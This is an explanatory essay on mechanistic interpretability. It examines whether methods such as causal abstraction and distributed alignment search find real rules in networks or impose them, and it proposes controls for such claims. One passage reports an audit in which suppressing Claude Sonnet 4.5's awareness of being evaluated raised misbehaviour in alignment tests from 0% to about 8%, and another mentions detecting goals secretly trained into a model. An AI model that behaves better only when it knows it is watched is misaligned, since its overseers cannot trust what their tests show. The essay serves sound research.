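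In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary published by AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that short explanations are unlikely for any model that can handle hard domains. They note that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp may be no longer than a paragraph. If an explanation that short were accurate, they suggest, developers could replace the model with something far simpler. They also cite Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, researchers would have solved the problem long ago.

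They argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule covers, so compressing the model into a few main features would lose those cases, which are often the ones that matter for safety. They support this with examples from the field's record. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding a group of components that seemed to carry out one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, but a slight change in the task's format made those components less effective.

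The best reply is that the size of a model doesn't measure the length of its rules. Huang's group extracted a three-line program from a transformer, although translating the transformer exactly took over 16 million lines. A far simpler system could have replaced that network, but training still produced the large one. A language model has to store a vast number of facts, which have no short summary, but it can also contain short procedures such as induction heads. The argument therefore counts against a one-paragraph explanation of a whole model, but much less against short explanations of particular abilities.

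Exceptions can't fully explain heuristics either, because addition has no exceptions and Llama still uses narrow neurons for it. These neurons more likely reflect how training builds up a computation from parts that each reduce the error a little. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves recommend looking for regularities in patterns of activity across many neurons. The circles that Llama uses for addition are such regularities, although researchers found them by tracing a mechanism.

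Their argument is strongest for tasks such as recognising pedestrians, where unusual cases are common and nobody can list them in advance. A rule that predicts 95% of a model's decisions in such a task may be only a soft law in practice, because the list of exceptions for the remaining 5% could be too long to use.

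## Whether interpretability methods find rules or impose them

Every claim about a mechanism in a language model depends on an interpretation of the model's activations, such as "this direction represents the label A". If researchers have enough freedom in choosing interpretations, they can make almost any network appear to follow almost any rule. Causal abstraction is the most precise theory of what a correct interpretation requires, but recent results show that many wrong interpretations can also meet its requirements.

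### Matching a network to an algorithm

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and a researcher thinks it first computes s = x + y and then adds z. On the input 1, 2, 3, this algorithm computes s = 3 and outputs 6. On 4, 5, 7, it computes s = 9 and outputs 16. If the researcher runs the algorithm on 1, 2, 3 but sets s to 9, its value on the second input, the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. If the network works the same way, replacing the activations that represent s with their values on 4, 5, 7 should make the network output 12 too. A rival algorithm that first computes y + z would output 1 + 12 = 13 if the researcher replaced y + z with its value on the second input. The two algorithms make different predictions under intervention, although they always agree on ordinary inputs.

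Such a swap is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a specific answer predicted in advance. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if some mapping connects the network's states to the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the two have matching effects. Researchers usually report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language for the field, which needs to avoid "just-so" stories about models.

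A variable can correspond to more than one unit. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network that takes two pairs of bits and should answer yes if both pairs match or neither does. For the first pair, two hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Either unit can be 0 whether or not the bits match, but the two activations are equal only when they do. The mapping therefore defines "the first pair matches" as equality between the two activations.

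A mapping can also supply a step that the network lacks. In another example from Geiger and colleagues, a circuit computes whether the first pair matches and computes the final answer directly from all four bits. No part of it represents whether the second pair matches. But the final answer and the result for the first pair together determine the result for the second. A reversible mapping can therefore translate this circuit exactly into one that checks both pairs and compares the results, even though the check on the second pair comes from the mapping.

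### Many explanations of one tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations of a very small network pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. They found 85 circuits that each still got every answer right with all the other units and connections removed. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to interpret a circuit's units as logic gates.

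One unit can have several interpretations because someone has to decide which activations count as 1. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 on the input (0, 0), 0.4 on (0, 1), 0.7 on (1, 0) and 1.2 on (1, 1). If everything above 0.2 counts as 1, the unit computes OR. With a threshold of 0.5 it copies the first input, and with a threshold of 1 it computes AND. If the later units are compatible with more than one of these readings, the number of possible interpretations multiplies.

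Méloux and colleagues used interchange interventions to test two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The tests didn't settle which algorithm the network used, because 159 mappings onto the network had perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping.

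XOR has only four basic cases, so it places few constraints on an interpretation. Richer tasks may help, since training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations. But a larger network trained on realistic data, to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Many of these explanations don't disagree about the rule. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different units. The finding that two different algorithms passed matters much more to the question of whether a network follows a rule. The dispute over permutation networks was between two different algorithms, and it ended with a third account that included parts of both.

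### When any network fits any algorithm

The mappings in that study assigned ranges of activations to 0 or 1. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens when a mapping can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

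1. The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some state that produces it.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Under these conditions, the mapping can carry out the algorithm even if the network contains nothing like it. A layer's state identifies the input, so the mapping can calculate any of the algorithm's variables from that state. After a swap, the mapping can calculate the answer that the algorithm would give and produce a state that makes the network give the same answer.

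Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings, because the proof doesn't show that anyone could find one from limited data. In a version of the two-pair task that used lists of numbers instead of bits, their most complex mapping reached over 80% interchange-intervention accuracy on an untrained network with random weights. They also tried the indirect-object task on Pythia language models, using an algorithm with one variable for the order of the names. For the model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer mapping scored almost perfectly throughout training, including before the first step, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The untrained networks don't meet the fifth condition, so the problem occurs in practice even where the theorem doesn't apply.

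Some algorithms still didn't fit. One of the three algorithms for the two-pair task stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of mapping. The group attributes this to the limited capacity of the mappings it trained.

Philosophers were arguing about a similar problem long before interpretability research. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes Hilary Putnam's theorem that every ordinary physical system runs every finite automaton without inputs or outputs, and John Searle's thesis that any sufficiently complex object implements any program under some description. Suppose a rock passes through four physical states in four seconds, and an automaton alternates between states A and B. If someone labels the rock's first and third states A and its second and fourth states B, the rock has "run" the automaton.

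David Chalmers replies that a system implements a computation only if the causal relations among its parts match the computation's structure. The rock's labels describe only what the rock did, not what it would have done in another state. Causal abstraction makes this reply precise by testing what happens under interventions. But the result for nonlinear mappings shows that intervention tests alone don't rule out trivial implementations, because a complex enough mapping can produce the right effects by itself.

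### Linear mappings can invent variables too

One possible remedy is to allow only linear mappings, which can identify variables only along directions in the activations. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the scores of linear mappings followed the model's own accuracy during training much more closely. But they sometimes exceeded it, so even linear mappings may learn part of the task themselves.

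In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a more specific weakness. They imagine a language model that follows English grammar and has one extra unit, which represents whether a sentence's subject is male or female. Nothing in the model reads this unit. A researcher could still find evidence for the absurd rule that men take "is" and women take "are".

Suppose, for example, that a gender value is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and that the model chooses "are" when a separate number value is positive. Both subjects are singular, so both have a number value of −0.5. The researcher's proposed variable is the sum of the gender and number values. A swap copies this sum from the sentence about the woman to the sentence about the man and leaves the difference between the man's two values unchanged.

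| | Gender value | Number value | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| "The woman" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "The man" with the copied sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The number value is now positive, so the model writes "the man are". The swap used one direction to tell the sentences apart and another to change the verb, and only the researcher's mapping connected the two directions. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They proved that such features exist for linear mappings under fairly mild conditions, and for rotations, the usual choice, under stricter ones. They also found this feature in Pythia-1B, a language model with no artificial extra unit.

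The second case uses a more plausible rule, adding in columns, which requires a variable for whether to carry a 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, a rotation couldn't isolate such a variable, but adding a small linear step in two dimensions was enough to do so. Copying the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and such swaps worked well on new sums. Yet removing the two dimensions reduced the model's accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model could do almost all its additions without the supposed carry variable, which fits the evidence that it adds with periodic features instead of columns.

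These results come from distributed alignment search, which adjusts the mapping until swaps produce the algorithm's answers. A high score therefore partly measures how successful the search was. This concern applies less to interventions without a trained mapping. For example, Yang's group patched the outputs of whole attention heads in Llama, and Li and Webb added the difference between two averages. They still had to choose where to intervene, but had much less freedom to connect unrelated directions.

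### Choosing between explanations that pass

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation didn't single out one of those that pass for the XOR networks, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different account. Simplicity helps more when the mapping counts towards the length of the explanation, as it should for the past-tense network. Researchers still haven't settled how to trade a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. They had the same argument about probes, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports that they never resolved it.

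*Evaluating Explanations* takes further criteria from the philosophy of science and finds that current methods often neglect simplicity, unification and general laws. An account of addition that also explains how a model counts months would rate higher on unification than one that covers only written sums.

Testing a mapping on new inputs can expose memorisation, but only if the inputs differ from the training examples in whatever the mapping memorised. Sutter and Minder's nonlinear mappings worked on new sentences with familiar names, but scored low when all the names were absent from the training data. Thavarasa and Sukumar's trained intervention also failed on a second pair of words. A parasite feature can still pass this kind of test, because the directions it connects may be general.

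Another approach is to compare models without first naming their algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To approximate this, they make variants of a model by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then check whether the model's activations resemble those of its variants more than those of a second model. The score is near 1 if the variants are no closer than the second model, and 0 if they are always closer.

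They first tested the score on transformers they had written by hand, so they knew which algorithm each one used. Each had to decide whether a list contained every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two looked for duplicates by counting. The score averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between a sorting and a counting algorithm. On the indirect-object task, it averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, but 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found that each family had its own consistent circuit.

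If the method is reliable, a researcher could study Pythia-160M and apply the interpretation to the much larger Pythia-2.8B. The comparison still depends on correctly identifying the components that don't matter, and it measures similarity using linear transformations. A researcher also can't tell from a high score what the shared algorithm is, unless one of the models was written by hand.

### Whether there is one explanation to find

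In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that trained networks contain explanations that researchers can extract. A network that generalises must have picked up some regularity in its training data, and that regularity allows a shorter description of what the network does. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires each intermediate step to match the network's activations.

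This gives researchers a reason to expect structure in a network that generalises, but the structure need not be a short rule. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks memorise or use bags of heuristics. Their standard also still faces the problem of mappings, because comparing a step in an algorithm with a vector of activations requires a mapping between them. Williams and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson. They compare networks to living things, which biologists study as molecules, cells and organs without treating any one level as the true one.

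These positions conflict less than they seem to. A network can have several correct descriptions at different levels, as the trigonometric networks do. But a description of Llama that includes a carry variable is incorrect, because removing the variable doesn't have the effect the description predicts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three conditions for a representation, based on work by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about a property, the model must use that information, and an intervention must be able to make the model mistake one case for another. The supposed carry variable meets the first and third conditions but apparently not the second.

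### Rules that the methods could miss

The opposite error is to report that a network has no rule when the method couldn't have found one. Suppose a variable is 1 when exactly one of two units is active. No single direction separates its two values, for the same reason that a single unit can't compute XOR. A later layer with its own hidden units could still use the variable, but a researcher who searched only for directions would conclude that it was absent.

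The two-pair task shows how hard it can be to tell the two errors apart. In Sutter and Minder's trained network, linear mappings found the variables for matching pairs in the early layers but did much worse in the third layer. Nonlinear mappings found them almost perfectly in every layer. The third layer may represent the variables in a nonlinear form, or the nonlinear mappings may have recalculated them from other information.

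Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that features are linear and rarely active, so results from these autoencoders can't be independent evidence that features have this form. Searches for small circuits have a similar bias, and could easily miss a rule as widely spread as the one in Sager's networks, or find only part of it. Failed extractions can mislead too. For example, the D-RASP method stops whenever a network breaks its assumption about layer normalisation.

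Backup components, like those in the indirect-object circuit, can also hide a mechanism by taking over its function, so the tiny loss of accuracy in Llama is strong evidence against the carry variable but not proof.

A rule could also be short in the network's own concepts and very long in human ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if people can't understand it even with help. They think the field can succeed only if few important concepts are alien. They call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and offer it as a conjecture, without arguing for it.

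### The pragmatic turn

Some researchers have responded by changing what counts as success. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its mechanistic interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team's reasons included superposition, backup mechanisms that interfere with interventions, and the large errors that remain when sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, measurable problems on current models used as stand-ins for a larger safety goal.

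Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first it tried to improve how well they reconstructed activations, but it couldn't tell from the scores whether the method was useful. It learned more from testing predictions. For instance, it expected classifiers built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses. When the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods did better.

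The team's main example is the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed its awareness of being evaluated. The model misbehaved in 0% of the alignment tests before the intervention, and in about 8% after researchers subtracted a direction calculated from a single pair of prompts. This helped the audit, but a direction's usefulness is weak evidence about how a model normally works, because parasite features also steer models successfully.

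Proxy tasks can test understanding as well as control. Google DeepMind suggests predicting the smallest change to a prompt that would stop a behaviour, or finding a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model. Researchers can use such tests without agreeing on the one true decomposition, and a false rule should fail some of them. The team still regards ambitious reverse-engineering as one of several worthwhile bets.

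The change has critics. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted the uses of their theories. A later reply, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that judging interpretability against simpler methods favours higher scores over understanding. The criticism matters for research on rules because someone who only wants to detect or suppress a behaviour may never need to find out whether a rule produces it.

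### Controls for a claim of "a rule" or "no rule"

A claim that a network contains a rule needs different controls from a claim that it lacks one, because a flexible method tends to find rules that aren't there, while a restrictive method tends to miss real ones.

| Claim | Control | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A rule | Run the same search on an untrained network and for a nonsense rule | The mapping can fit almost anything |
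| A rule | Test on kinds of input that the search never used, such as new names | The mapping has memorised its examples |
| A rule | Search just as hard for a rival algorithm | Several algorithms pass equally well |
| A rule | Remove the proposed variable, and compare the effect with removing random directions | The model doesn't use the variable |
| No rule | Run the method on a network built to contain the rule in a distributed form | The method can't detect such a rule |
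| No rule | Allow a more flexible mapping, with all the controls above | The variable has a nonlinear form |
| No rule | Intervene on possible backup components together | Another component hides the effect |

The carry variable in Llama would have failed the first control as well as the fourth. With the same kind of mapping, Sutter and colleagues could use the difference between sums with and without a carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10. No rule for adding in columns would do that. Researchers haven't applied the fifth control to many negative claims, although compilers such as Tracr make it possible for small networks. They would first have to mix Tracr's separate variables and spread them over many units, as training often does.
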